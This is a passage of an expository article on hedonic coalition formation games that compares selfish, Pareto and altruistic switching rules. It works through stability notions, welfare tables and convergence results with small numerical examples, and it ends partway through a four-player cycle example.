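# Selfish, Pareto and altruistic preference orders in hedonic coalition formation

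## What a hedonic coalition game is and when a partition is stable

A hedonic coalition game is a model from game theory in which players divide into groups and each player cares only about who else is in its own group. The players may be people, firms, countries or machines. They settle only who goes with whom, without bargaining over money or choosing what a group does once it has formed. Zech and Bullinger (2025), in *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games*, list applications including research teams, task allocation among wireless devices and community detection in social networks. Much of the theory concerns stability, which is whether a division will last when players are free to move.

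### Players, coalitions and preferences

A hedonic coalition game has a finite set of n players. A coalition is any non-empty group of players, including a single player. A partition π divides all the players into non-overlapping coalitions, so each player i belongs to exactly one coalition, π(i). Three players have five possible partitions: everyone alone (the singleton partition), three partitions with one pair and one player alone, and everyone together (the grand coalition).

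Each player ranks the coalitions that contain it. With n players, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these, or four when n is 3 and 512 when n is 10. The ranking can include ties, but it has to be complete (the player can compare any two coalitions), reflexive (each coalition is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C).

Payoffs represent such a ranking if the player's payoff is higher for one coalition than for another exactly when it prefers the first. Different payoffs can represent the same ranking, as 3, 2, 1 and 300, 2, 1 do. The lecture notes *Non-Transferable Utility Games (NTU games)* use only the ranking, since a player may enjoy one coalition more than another without being able to tell by how much. Zech and Bullinger work with what they call cardinal hedonic games, which have numerical payoffs. The ranking is enough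 to determine whether a player gains by moving, but any calculation that adds one player's payoff to another's needs the numbers.

### The hedonic condition

In a hedonic game, a player's payoff depends on the members of its own coalition and not on how the other players are grouped. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (Suksompong, 2018) gives the example of a teacher who splits a class into project groups and sets each group's workload according to its size. If the students care only about how much work they have to do, each student can judge their situation by looking only at their own group.

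Suppose the teacher adds a prize for the best project, and two groups merge to pool their strongest members. A student in a third group has the same companions and workload as before, but a smaller chance of the prize. The condition fails, and no ranking of the student's own coalitions can describe the student's preferences. Such cases call for a partition function, which assigns a value to each coalition given the whole partition. The lecture notes *Outside of the traditional games* define spillovers in that setting as positive when a merger of two coalitions never lowers the value of any other. The class prize creates negative spillovers. In a hedonic game, a merger doesn't affect anyone outside it, so when one player moves, only that player and the members of the coalitions it leaves and joins can gain or lose.

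In the earlier model of Drèze and Greenberg (1980), presented in *Hedonic Coalitions*, each player's payoff depends on both the goods it consumes and the coalition it belongs to. They found that reaching an efficient outcome may require transfers of goods between coalitions, and they introduced two concepts of individual stability. According to Karakaya (2011), in *Hedonic coalition formation games*, they called the dependence on fellow members the "hedonic aspect", and two decades later Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001) and Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, introduced the formal model that keeps this dependence but leaves out the goods. Karakaya describes this later model as a reduced form of a more general game, since the players know in advance how each coalition would divide its total payoff and can therefore rank coalitions directly.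 The older marriage and roommate problems, where each player cares only about its partner, are special cases.

### Switches and consent

In a switch, one player leaves its coalition to join another or to be alone, while everyone else stays where they are. If the partition has k coalitions, a player has at most k possible switches, because it can join any of the other k − 1 coalitions or, if it is not already alone, form its own. Checking whether the mover prefers its new coalition in every possible switch therefore takes at most n × k comparisons for n players, which is easy by hand for small games.

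Bogomolnaia and Jackson also introduced three notions of stability, which differ in whose consent a player needs to switch coalitions. In all three, the player who switches must strictly gain. Another player consents if the switch does not make them worse off.

A partition is Nash-stable if no player can gain by any switch, even one that other players would object to. Karakaya compares such a switch to a citizen of one European Union country moving to another without needing permission from either country.

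A partition is individually stable if no player can gain by moving to a coalition whose members all accept the move. The player needs no consent from the coalition it leaves, just as someone can resign from a club without permission but needs another club's approval to join it. A player can also leave to be alone without anyone's consent.

It is contractually individually stable if no player can gain by a switch that every member of both coalitions accepts, the one left and the one joined. Karakaya's example is a criminal organization, which lets nobody in without approval and lets nobody out either, because a departing member knows its secrets. (The remaining combination, free entry with approval needed to leave, resembles a volunteer army. Sung and Dimitrov named it contractual Nash stability in 2007.)

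Each added consent requirement rules out some switches and permits no new ones, which makes it easier for a partition to be stable. Every Nash-stable partition is therefore individually stable, and every individually stable partition is contractually individually stable. Of the three kinds, only a contractually individually stable partition is guaranteed to exist in every hedonic game, a result Suksompong credits to Ballester (2004).

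Two of the three switching rules fit this scheme. The selfish rule permits the switches that Nash stability excludes, and the Pareto rule permits the switches that contractual individual stability excludes. The altruistic rule does not fit because it is based on summed payoffs and allows players to make a switch that lowers their own payoff.

### The undesired guest

A three-player game with the name "an undesired guest" separates the three notions. Players 1 and 2 like each other and dislike player 3, who wants company and would like both of them best. With ≻ for "strictly preferred to", the rankings in *Non-Transferable Utility Games (NTU games)* are:

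- Player 1: {1,2} ≻ {1} ≻ {1,2,3} ≻ {1,3}
- Player 2: {1,2} ≻ {2} ≻ {1,2,3} ≻ {2,3}
- Player 3: {1,2,3} ≻ {2,3} ≻ {1,3} ≻ {3}

In the partition {1,2}, {3}, players 1 and 2 are in their favourite coalition, so neither can gain by switching. Player 3 is in its worst coalition and gains by joining the pair, which means the partition is not Nash-stable. Individual stability, however, also requires the coalition being joined to accept the switch. Players 1 and 2 both rank {1,2} above {1,2,3}, and an objection from either is enough to block it. Since player 3 has no other switch, the partition is individually stable and therefore also contractually individually stable.

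The same procedure settles the other four.

| Partition | A switch by which the mover gains | Individually stable? | Contractually individually stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | 1 joins 2 | No | No |
| {1,2}, {3} | 3 joins 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes |
| {1,3}, {2} | 1 goes alone | No | Yes |
| {2,3}, {1} | 2 joins 1 | No | Yes |
| {1,2,3} | 1 goes alone | No | Yes |

Every row has an entry in the second column, so the game has no Nash-stable partition. One partition is individually stable and four are contractually individually stable. The last three rows have a "Yes" because the players left behind would veto the move. In {1,3}, {2}, player 1 would rather be alone, but player 3 objects because it would lose its only companion. In the grand coalition, player 1 also wants to leave, and even player 2 objects because it would be left alone with the guest.

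Those three partitions also fail a more basic requirement, individual rationality, which means that no player is worse off than it would be alone. Nash-stable and individually stable partitions always meet it, because a player that prefers to be alone can leave its coalition. Contractually individually stable partitions may not, because such a player may not be free to leave.

### Additively separable games and total welfare

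Listing a full ranking for every player soon becomes impractical: ten players would need 5,120 entries between them. An additively separable game replaces the rankings with values that players put on one another. Player i puts a value vᵢ(j) on each other player j, and its payoff from a coalition C is

uᵢ(C) = Σ vᵢ(j), summed over every j in C other than i.

Being alone gives 0, and ten players now need only 90 numbers, but some preferences can't be represented this way. Suksompong gives a three-player game in which each player gets 0 alone, 1 in any pair and −8 when all three are together. Adding player 3 raises player 1's payoff from 0 to 1 when player 1 is alone, but lowers it from 1 to −8 when player 2 is already there, so v₁(3) would have to be both positive and negative.

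The undesired guest does fit. For example, the values v₁(2) = v₂(1) = 1, v₁(3) = v₂(3) = −2, v₃(1) = 1 and v₃(2) = 2 reproduce the rankings. In the grand coalition, player 1 gets 1 − 2 = −1, which matches its ranking because this is worse than being alone but better than the −2 it gets with only player 3.

An additively separable game is symmetric if the two players in every pair value each other equally, so that vᵢ(j) = vⱼ(i). This game is not symmetric, because player 1 values player 3 at −2 while player 3 values player 1 at 1. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (Pagano and Schlenga, 2026) cites Bogomolnaia and Jackson for the theorem that every symmetric additively separable game has a Nash-stable partition.

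Total welfare, W, which economists also call utilitarian welfare, is the sum of all players' payoffs. It depends on the numbers and not only on the rankings. For example, tripling both of player 3's values can change W, but it doesn't change how player 3 ranks its coalitions or any verdict in the table above.

| Partition | Payoffs of players 1, 2, 3 | W | W with player 3's values tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
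| {1}, {2}, {3} | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| {1,3}, {2} | −2, 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| {2,3}, {1} | 0, −2, 2 | 0 | 4 |
| {1,2,3} | −1, −1, 3 | 1 | 7 |

The tripling moves the highest W from the partition where the guest stays out to the one where everyone is together. Pagano and Schlenga regard this as a weakness of total welfare, because players can compete for priority by "naming the bigger number". Comparing partitions by W makes sense only if there is reason to think that one unit of payoff means the same for every player, as it might when payoffs are minutes saved or money earned.

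W also doesn't depend on which player in a pair holds which value. When i and j share a coalition, they add vᵢ(j) + vⱼ(i) to the total, so replacing both values with their average changes no partition's W. In the original guest game, this replacement makes the values symmetric: 1 for players 1 and 2, −½ for players 1 and 3, and 0 for players 2 and 3. Yet {1,2}, {3} is now Nash-stable, because player 3 would get −½ by joining the pair. Two games can therefore have the same welfare for every partition but different stable partitions.

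### Pareto optimality and the core

A partition is Pareto-optimal if no other partition makes someone better off and nobody worse off, however many players move at once. In the guest game, only the singleton partition fails this test, because {1,2}, {3} makes players 1 and 2 better off while player 3 is still alone. The other four partitions pass, including {1,3}, {2}, where player 1 has its worst possible outcome and W is negative. Pareto optimality is a weak requirement that does not measure how gains and losses are spread. Unlike W, it can be checked from the players' rankings alone.

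Every Pareto-optimal partition is contractually individually stable. If a player gains by switching coalitions and both coalitions accept the switch, nobody in either coalition is worse off, and by the hedonic condition nobody else is affected. The switch would therefore be a Pareto improvement, which is impossible if the partition is Pareto optimal. The converse can fail because some improvements need several players to move together.

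Core stability considers groups rather than single players. A partition is core-stable if no set of players could all strictly gain by leaving to form their own coalition. The partition {1,2}, {3} is core-stable but not Nash-stable, and in other games the reverse can hold.

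## Writing down the three preference orders

Chu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Design of Two-Level Incentive Mechanisms for Hierarchical Federated Learning*, set out the selfish, Pareto and altruistic orders side by side as formulas. They study federated learning, which trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many devices. Each device sends its results to one of several edge servers, which combine these and pass them to a central server. The devices that report to the same edge server form a coalition, and a device changes servers if its preference order favours the move.

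They present each order as a way to fix a problem with the previous one. Selfish devices may keep changing servers even when this harms other devices, so the Pareto order lets a device move only if no device loses. This restriction can block so many moves that neither the devices nor their coalitions improve much, so the altruistic order loosens it by weighing gains against losses.

### The formulas

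Suppose player i belongs to coalition S and considers joining coalition T, where T is empty if i would be alone. S−i denotes S without i, and T+i denotes T with i added. W(S) is the sum of the payoffs of the members of S, with W(∅) = 0, and W without an argument still means the total over all players.

The selfish rule allows the switch if

uᵢ(T+i) > uᵢ(S).

The Pareto rule allows it if the same inequality holds and, in addition,

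uₖ(T+i) ≥ uₖ(T) for every k in T, and

uₖ(S−i) ≥ uₖ(S) for every k in S−i.

The altruistic rule allows it if

W(T+i) + W(S−i) > W(T) + W(S).

Chu and colleagues have ≥ in place of each > here, a difference that turns out to matter.

An additively separable game with three players illustrates the formulas. A values B at 1 and C at 3. B values A at 1 and C at −2. C values A at 3 and B at 2.

Suppose the coalitions are {A,B} and {C}, and A leaves B to join C. A's payoff rises from 1 to 3, so the selfish rule allows the switch. C's payoff rises from 0 to 3, but B's falls from 1 to 0, so the Pareto rule forbids it. The altruistic rule allows it because the combined payoff of the two coalitions rises from 2 to 6.

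In the altruistic sum, the mover's payoff is one term with the same weight as anyone else's.

### What a player has to know

To apply the selfish rule, a player compares two of its own payoffs. It needs no information about what anyone else gets.

The Pareto rule also requires an answer from every other member of both coalitions. If S and T have five members each, that makes ten comparisons, including the mover's own. The other nine players only have to report whether the switch would make them worse off, so rankings are enough, but a single false objection stops the switch.

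Under the altruistic rule, the mover has to know how much the others gain or lose, measured in the same unit for everyone. Four totals are enough, W(S), W(S−i), W(T) and W(T+i), if someone in each coalition computes them. Members may misreport here too. A member who overstates its loss can block a switch, and one who overstates its gain can cause a switch that lowers the true total.

Both tests are much shorter in additively separable games because the values that don't involve the mover cancel. The altruistic test then compares the total value that the mover and the members of T assign to each other with the same total for the mover and its present companions. These totals are 1 + 1 = 2 for A and B, 3 + 3 = 6 for A and C, and −2 + 2 = 0 for B and C. The Pareto test requires that the mover gains, that every companion it leaves values it at zero or less, and that every player it joins values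 it at zero or more.

### Testing the orders as preference relations

A player's preferences in a hedonic game must be complete, reflexive and transitive. *Altruism in Coalition Formation Games* (2023) calls this a "complete weak order". Chu and colleagues set the same requirement and give the three orders as examples.

The selfish order passes at once. It gives each coalition a number, the player's own payoff, and any two numbers can be compared.

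The altruistic order doesn't look like a ranking of coalitions, since its formula involves two coalitions before and after a move. Moving the terms around changes that:

W(T+i) − W(T) > W(S) − W(S−i).

The left side is player i's marginal contribution to the coalition it would join, and the right side is its marginal contribution to the coalition it is in. The altruistic order ranks each coalition S by one number, W(S) − W(S−i), so it too is complete, reflexive and transitive.

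| Coalition | B's own payoff | B's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| {B} | 0 | 0 |
| {A,B} | 1 | 2 |
| {B,C} | −2 | 0 |
| {A,B,C} | −1 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

B prefers being alone to being in the grand coalition with both others if it ranks coalitions by its own payoff. Ranking by marginal contribution reverses this preference, because B adds 2 to the grand coalition's total.

Running the altruistic rule on a game is therefore the same as running the selfish rule on a second game, in which marginal contributions replace payoffs. If the original game is additively separable, the second one is additively separable and symmetric, because i and j both count the same sum vᵢ(j) + vⱼ(i) for being together. The theorem of Bogomolnaia and Jackson on symmetric games then guarantees a partition that is stable under the altruistic rule. (A more general argument, with total welfare as the potential function,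 covers every hedonic game.)

Lu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Task-Driven Multi-UAV Coalition Formation Mechanism*, arrived at this order by another route. They wanted drones to form teams suited to their tasks, and found the selfish and Pareto orders inadequate. Their "marginal utility order" adds the drone's own payoff in a team to the changes its presence makes in its teammates' payoffs. With u for payoffs and g for a teammate, the score of team S for drone j is

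uⱼ(S) + Σ [u_g(S) − u_g(S−j)], summed over every g in S−j.

The terms that refer to S add up to W(S), and those that refer to S−j add up to W(S−j). The score is therefore the marginal contribution, and the marginal utility order is the same as the altruistic order. Lu and colleagues divide each team's total among its members by the Shapley value, which gives each member its average contribution over all the sequences in which the team could have assembled. That division affects what each drone receives but not how the marginal utility order ranks teams, because the shares always add up to the team's total.

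The rearrangement relies on the hedonic condition because W(S−i) has to be the same wherever player i goes. In the game of Chu and colleagues it may not be, because after a switch the two coalitions involved pool their radio bandwidth and divide it again. The payoff to the devices left behind then depends on which coalition the player joined. The altruistic formula can still test any particular switch in such a game, but a coalition no longer has a single marginal contribution to rank it by.

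The Pareto order is transitive but not complete. For example, it leaves A's coalitions {A,B} and {A,C} unranked, even though A prefers C's company. By the formula, {A,C} is not at least as good as {A,B}, because B would be worse off if A left, and {A,B} is not at least as good as {A,C}, because A would be worse off. Taken literally, the formula also makes the order non-reflexive, because {A,B} could be at least as good as itself only if B were no worse off with A and also no worse off without A. Chu and colleagues avoid this second problem by applying the formula only to two different coalitions.

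The Pareto order is better treated as a filter that removes from the mover's own ranking every switch to which someone in either coalition objects. In a program, the instruction "move to the coalition you prefer most" is enough under the selfish or altruistic order, except when there are ties. Under the Pareto order, two permitted destinations may have no ranking between them, so the program needs a further criterion, such as the mover's own payoff.

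### Where the Pareto order came from

The Pareto order began as a way of comparing whole divisions of a group, and it was never meant to be complete. In *A Generic Approach to Coalition Formation*, Apt and Witzel (2007) studied how coalitions form when the only possible steps are merges, in which several coalitions become one, and splits, in which one coalition becomes several. A step goes ahead if it leaves the players involved better divided. "Better" can mean many things, so they listed the properties that any suitable comparison must have.

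A preference order over divisions must be irreflexive, so that no division is better than itself, and transitive. It must also be monotonic, which means roughly that an improvement for some of the players remains an improvement when the coalitions of the other players are added. These conditions rule out some natural candidates. Judging a division by its worst-off member isn't monotonic. A payoff of 2 beats a payoff of 1, but adding another player with 0 to both sides leaves the worst-off member with 0 either way. Majority rule, under which a division wins if more players gain than lose, isn't transitive. Apt and Witzel show this with three lists of payoffs, where (2,3,0) beats (1,2,2) and (1,2,2) beats (3,1,1), but (3,1,1) beats (2,3,0).

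The Pareto and utilitarian orders both meet all the conditions. Under the Pareto order, one list of payoffs beats another if no player has less and at least one has more. The utilitarian order compares the sums of the payoffs. When the step is a switch by a single player, the utilitarian order gives exactly the altruistic rule.

In the tutorial *Coalitional Game Theory for Communication Networks* (2009), Saad, Han and colleagues brought the utilitarian and Pareto orders to network engineers, singling them out as the important ones in Apt and Witzel's collection. They recommend the utilitarian order for games in which members can share a coalition's total freely, and the Pareto order whether or not they can. In a companion application, *Coalitional Games for Distributed Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (2009), Saad, Han and colleagues used the Pareto order for radio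 users who listen together for the licensed owner of a frequency. The users' payoffs reflect the chances of missing the owner's signal and of raising a false alarm, and one user can't transfer such a payoff to another. *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks* (2015) described the Pareto order as a popular choice, again for testing merges and splits.

The Pareto rule for switches differs from Apt and Witzel's earlier Pareto order on divisions in two ways. The first is that the rule requires the moving player to gain, whereas in the order the player who gains can be anyone. Suppose a player is indifferent between staying and leaving, and its companions would prefer it to leave. Its departure is an improvement in the Pareto order, but the Pareto rule forbids it because the mover gains nothing.

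The other difference is the kind of step. A lone player who joins a coalition makes a merge, and a player who leaves a coalition to be alone makes a split. Going straight from one group to another is neither, and Apt and Witzel call it a transfer and leave it for later work. For A to leave B for C using only merges and splits, {A,B} would have to split before A and C could merge, and A and B would each lose 1 in the split. Both the Pareto and the utilitarian order rule out that split, so A cannot go on to merge with C.

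### The same names for different rules

Papers on coalition formation use "Pareto order" and "selfish" in different ways, so the inequalities are a safer guide than the names. Al-Abiad, Douik and Hossain (2019), in *Coalition Formation Game for Delay Reduction in Instantly Decodable Network Coding*, describe the Pareto order as one in which no player moves to a coalition if somebody there would be worse off, and then call this "selfish behavior". Chu and colleagues use "selfish" for nearly the opposite rule. The description also mentions only the coalition that the player joins. On its own, it gives the consent requirement of individual stability, which is weaker than that of the Pareto rule, but the conditions Al-Abiad and colleagues later set for merges and splits protect all the players involved.

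*Digital Twin-Empowered Task Assignment in Aerial MEC Network* (2024) calls Apt and Witzel's comparison between two sets of coalitions the "Pareto optimal rule". This name could be confused with Pareto optimality, but a partition that is preferred to one alternative under the rule isn't Pareto-optimal if another alternative is preferred to it.

"Selfish" can also mean only that players decide for themselves. In *The Coalitional Switch off Game of Service Providers* (2012), players make "selfish decisions" by moving to any coalition they strictly prefer. The switch rule works with any preference function, so if that function were marginal contribution, these decisions would be altruistic switches.

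Papers often use the altruistic order without calling it altruistic. Besides Lu and colleagues' version, one example is *Coalition Game based User Association for mmWave Mobile Relay Systems* (2021), in which users in a railway communication system choose coalitions by the combined utility of the old and new coalitions.

The word "stable" also has to be read carefully. Lu and colleagues define a stable partition as one in which no drone can raise its own utility by changing its task, although their drones choose teams by marginal utility. If "its own utility" means the drone's own payoff, this is the selfish test, and a partition where altruistic switching has stopped may fail it.

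### Why a switch needs a strict gain

Chu and colleagues let a device switch whenever the new coalition is at least as good as the old one, so a device can switch even when the two are tied. If two players value each other at 0, each gets 0 whether they are together or apart. With ≥ in the formulas, all three rules allow one player to join the other, leave, and join again indefinitely, so neither of the game's two partitions is stable. With a strict inequality, both are stable.

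Ties can also occur in less empty games. W is 0 when A, B and C are all alone, and it is still 0 when B and C are together and A is alone, because C's gain of 2 cancels B's loss of 2. An altruistic rule that accepted ties would let B join C and leave again any number of times.

Apt and Witzel's proof that merging and splitting must end relies on the strict inequality. Each step leads to a partition that is strictly better than the last and, by transitivity, strictly better than every earlier one. The sequence can't return to an earlier partition because, by irreflexivity, no partition is strictly better than itself. Since there are finitely many partitions, the sequence must end. In an earlier version of the paper, Apt and Witzel allowed comparisons that accept ties, but proved termination only for those that don't.

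The switch rules in *The Coalitional Switch off Game of Service Providers* and in the railway system both require strict preference. Lu and colleagues make the reverse of Chu and colleagues' mistake. They define "at least as good as" by a strict inequality, so no coalition is at least as good as itself. This definition of weak preference is wrong, but the strict inequality is the right test for a switch. In a computer program, even > may not be enough, because rounding errors can make equal payoffs look different. Requiring the gain to exceed a small threshold avoids this.

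A strict inequality removes loops that consist of ties. The selfish rule can still cycle, because each successive mover can gain while making someone who moved earlier worse off.

### Every Pareto switch is also selfish and altruistic

Suppose the Pareto rule allows a switch. The mover strictly gains, which is all the selfish rule requires. For the altruistic rule, write out the change in the summed payoffs of the two coalitions:

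[uᵢ(T+i) − uᵢ(S)] + Σ [uₖ(T+i) − uₖ(T)] + Σ [uₖ(S−i) − uₖ(S)],

where the first sum runs over the players in T and the second over those in S−i. The mover's bracket is positive. No other bracket is negative, because nobody else loses. The total is therefore positive, and the altruistic rule allows the switch as well.

For stability the inclusion runs the other way. Every Pareto switch is also both a selfish switch and an altruistic switch, so a partition that permits no switches of one of those two kinds permits no Pareto switches. Every partition that is stable under the selfish rule or the altruistic rule is therefore stable under the Pareto rule, which has at least as many stable partitions as either of them. This holds for any payoffs, additively separable or not.

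Between the selfish and altruistic rules there is no inclusion in either direction. The game with A, B and C has 24 possible switches, if one counts "A joins B" and "B joins A" separately:

| Which rules allow the switch | Number of switches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | From everyone alone, A joins B |
| Selfish and altruistic, not Pareto | 3 | From {A,B}, {C}, A leaves B for C |
| Selfish only | 3 | From {A,B,C}, B goes alone |
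| Altruistic only | 1 | From {A,C}, {B}, B joins the pair |
| None | 11 | From {A,C}, {B}, A goes alone |

The three switches in the second row show that the Pareto rule is stricter than the selfish and altruistic rules combined. A switch can benefit the mover and raise the total but still leave somebody worse off.

### The three-player game in full

The three rules lead to different places from {A,B}, {C}, where W is 2.

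Under the Pareto rule, no one moves and W stays at 2. A and B can't leave each other, because whichever left would make the other worse off. Neither would gain by going alone, and B would lose by joining C. C would rise from 0 to 5 by joining them, and A would also gain, but B would fall from 1 to −1.

The selfish rule allows two switches. A can leave B for C, which gives {A,C}, {B}, with payoffs of 3, 0 and 3 for A, B and C, so W is 6. Nobody wants to move from there, since A and C would both lose by leaving and B would rather be alone than join them. Alternatively, C can join A and B, which raises W to 8. B's payoff is then −1, so B leaves, which again gives {A,C}, {B}. B's departure lowers W to 6, because B gains 1 while A loses 1 and C loses 2.

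The altruistic rule allows the same two switches at the start. If C joins the pair, W is 8. If A leaves for C, W is 6, and B then joins them although its payoff drops from 0 to −1, because A gains 1 and C gains 2. Both paths end in the grand coalition with payoffs of 4, −1 and 5 for A, B and C, which leaves B worse off than alone.

Repeating these checks for all five partitions finds every stable one. For each unstable partition, the table gives a switch that the rule allows.

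| Partition | Payoffs of A, B, C | W | Stable under the selfish rule? | Stable under the Pareto rule? | Stable under the altruistic rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No: A joins B | No: A joins B | No: A joins B |
| {A,B}, {C} | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | No: C joins the pair | Yes | No: C joins the pair |
| {A,C}, {B} | 3, 0, 3 | 6 | Yes | Yes | No: B joins the pair |
| {B,C}, {A} | 0, −2, 2 | 0 | No: C joins A | No: C joins A | No: C joins A |
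| {A,B,C} | 4, −1, 5 | 8 | No: B goes alone | Yes | Yes |

The selfish and altruistic rules each have one stable partition, and the two partitions are different. The Pareto rule has three, including both of those.

The Pareto rule has three possible stopping places, so its result depends heavily on where it starts. From {B,C}, {A}, it lets A join the other two, because B's payoff rises from −2 to −1 and A and C gain more. This forms the grand coalition, which has the highest W in the game. If all three players start alone, W can end at 2 or at 6, depending on whether A first pairs with B or with C.

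The altruistic rule ends in the grand coalition from every starting partition. The selfish rule can end only at {A,C}, {B}, but from some starting partitions it may never end. If everyone starts alone, C can gain by joining B, and B can then gain by leaving, so everyone is alone again.

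## Running the selfish rule: when switching ends and when it cycles

The loop between B and C occurs only because C joins B for a payoff of 2 when it could join A for 3. If every player that moves chooses its highest available payoff, the selfish rule ends at {A,C}, {B} from any starting partition of that game. In other games, the rule cycles even when players choose this way.

### The procedure

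A run of the selfish rule has six steps:

1. Choose a starting partition and write down each player's payoff.
2. Pick a player.
3. Work out what this player would get in each of the other coalitions and alone.
4. If the best of these payoffs is strictly higher than its present one, move the player there and update the payoffs in both coalitions. Otherwise leave it where it is.
5. Pick another player and repeat steps 3 and 4.
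6. Stop when all the players have had a turn since the last switch and none has moved.

The last step guarantees that the final partition is Nash-stable. A player that stayed in its coalition early in the final pass doesn't need to be checked again, because the partition hasn't changed since.

In *Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents*, Saad, Han and colleagues (2010) use this kind of procedure for drones and other mobile agents that travel between tasks, collect data and send it to a receiver. Both the agents and the tasks are players. A coalition's value rises with the data it delivers and falls with the delay, and its members share that value equally. The players take turns, and each moves to the coalition where its share is largest.

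Chu and colleagues pick a device at random and then another edge server at random, and the device compares only that server with its own. Their loop runs "until the coalition partition converges to a final stable partition", so a program needs a separate test for stability. Stopping after many rounds without a switch can miss one that is still available. With 20 devices and 5 servers, there are 80 combinations of a device and a new server. If exactly one of them offers a gain, the chance that 100 random rounds all miss it is (79/80)¹⁰⁰, or about 28%. Checking all 80 combinations in turn is certain to find it.

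The program also needs a way to stop if switching never ends. The number of possible partitions is finite (15 for four players and 115,975 for ten), so an endless run must eventually revisit one. If the players move in a fixed order and break ties in a fixed way, the program can record each partition and the player whose turn is next. When a combination recurs, the run will repeat forever, so the program can stop.

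If the program picks players at random, a repeated partition doesn't prove this, because a different player may move next time. In the game with A, B and C, for example, random picks may send C to B and B away again several times. But some sequence of switches leads from every partition to {A,C}, {B}, so the run will eventually reach that partition with probability 1.

### Why switching always ends in symmetric games

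We can prove that a run ends by finding a potential function, a number that rises with every switch. Symmetric additively separable games have a simple one, the sum P of v(i,j) over all pairs of players i and j that share a coalition, where v(i,j) is the value each puts on the other.

When player i leaves coalition S for coalition T, the only pairs affected are those that include i. P loses the values of i's pairs with its old companions, which add up to uᵢ(S), and gains the values of its pairs with its new ones, which add up to uᵢ(T+i). Therefore

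change in P = uᵢ(T+i) − uᵢ(S),

which is the mover's own gain. The selfish rule requires this to be positive, so P rises with every switch and no partition can recur. Since there are finitely many partitions, the run ends, whatever the starting partition and whoever moves when.

Both players in a pair receive v(i,j), so W = 2P. Every selfish switch therefore raises total welfare by twice the mover's gain. Each of the other players may gain or lose, but together they gain exactly as much as the mover.

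The averaged version of the game with A, B and C shows this. A and B now value each other at 1, A and C at 3, and B and C at 0. Suppose A and B start together:

| Switch | Mover's gain | W before | W after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaves B for C | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 | 6 |
| B joins A and C | 1 − 0 = 1 | 6 | 8 |

The run ends in the grand coalition, with payoffs of 4 for A, 1 for B and 3 for C. In the original game, B would leave again because it values C at −2.

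Bogomolnaia and Jackson's theorem guarantees that symmetric games have a Nash-stable partition, and this argument shows that selfish switching always reaches one, although it may take very many switches. Multiplying all of one player's values by the same positive number doesn't change which switches it gains from, so the guarantee also covers games that become symmetric after such rescaling. In these games, however, a selfish switch can lower W. Suppose that A and B value each other at 1, A and C value each other at 2, and B's values are then multiplied by 10. When A leaves B for C, P rises by 1, but W falls from 11 to 4 because B loses 10.

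Suksompong's subset-neutral games extend the symmetric case to values for larger groups. A trio, for example, may have a value in addition to the values of its pairs, as long as all three members count it equally. A mover's payoff is still the sum of the values of all the groups that include it, so its gain again equals the rise in the potential. Brandt, Bullinger and Wilczynski (2022) point out in *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* that the potential function Suksompong used to prove that a Nash-stable partition exists also implies that switching ends.

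### Guarantees that depend on consent

Outside these classes, switching is usually guaranteed to end only if the members of the coalition being joined must accept the mover. The run then ends at an individually stable partition, which need not be Nash-stable. In a two-player example from *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (Caskurlu and Kizilkaya, 2022), player 1 gets 1 alone, player 2 gets 3 alone, and each gets 2 if they are together. Without this requirement, player 1 gains by joining player 2, who then gains by leaving, and the cycle repeats forever because neither partition is Nash-stable. If player 2 can refuse entry, both stay alone and the partition is individually stable.

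This game belongs to a class with the common ranking property, in which all members of a coalition receive the same payoff, as when partners share profits equally. In this class, switching with consent always ends. To prove it, Caskurlu and Kizilkaya list all players' payoffs from highest to lowest and rank such lists by the first place where they differ. When a player moves with consent, everyone in the enlarged coalition gets more than the mover had before, and no one who was already there loses. Only the players the mover left behind can lose, and their payoffs were already lower than the new coalition's. The list therefore moves up in the ranking, even if W falls.

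In an anonymous game, players care only about the size of their coalition. Their preferences are single-peaked if each has a favourite size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it on either side. Brandt and colleagues prove that switching with consent always ends in such games. They suppose a cycle exists and consider the smallest coalition that anyone leaves in it. The members left behind form an even smaller coalition, so no one leaves it. Anyone who joins them comes from a larger coalition and, because preferences are single-peaked, never returns to one that large, so the cycle can't close.

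Without single-peaked preferences, switching is no longer guaranteed to end. Brandt and colleagues construct an anonymous game with 15 players that has no individually stable partition; the smallest previous example had 63. In another game, with seven players, an individually stable partition exists, but switching can cycle when it starts from either the singleton partition or the grand coalition.

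Diversity games, in which every player is either red or blue and cares about the proportion of red players in its coalition, always have an individually stable partition. Extensive simulations by Boehmer and Elkind suggested that switching with consent ends in these games, but Brandt and colleagues then found cycles. They prove that switching ends if four conditions hold: preferences are single-peaked, there are no ties, everyone starts alone, and no player joins a coalition made up only of its own colour. If any one condition fails, a cycle is possible.

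| Type of game | Does selfish switching always end? | Does it always end with the consent of the coalition joined? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric additively separable | Yes | Yes |
| Subset-neutral | Yes | Yes |
| Equal payoffs within each coalition | No | Yes |
| Anonymous, single-peaked | No | Yes |
| Diversity | No | Only under further conditions |
| Additively separable, not symmetric | No | No |

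The two-player chase explains every "No" in the middle column. It requires only one player who prefers company and another who prefers to be alone, and all four classes marked "No" allow such a pair.

In fractional games, a player's payoff is the sum of its values for its companions divided by the size of the coalition. Symmetric values alone do not guarantee that switching with consent ends in these games. It does end if the values are also all 0 or 1 and every player starts alone. With other symmetric values, a fractional game may have no individually stable partition.

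### A four-player cycle

The two-player chase might seem to need someone who does well alone. The next game cycles even though everyone gets 0 alone. The players are F, L, X and Y, and each member of a coalition receives the same payoff:

- 3 in {L,X} and {L,Y}
- 2 in {F,L,X} and {F,L,Y}
- 1 in {F,X} and {F,Y}
- 0 in every other coalition

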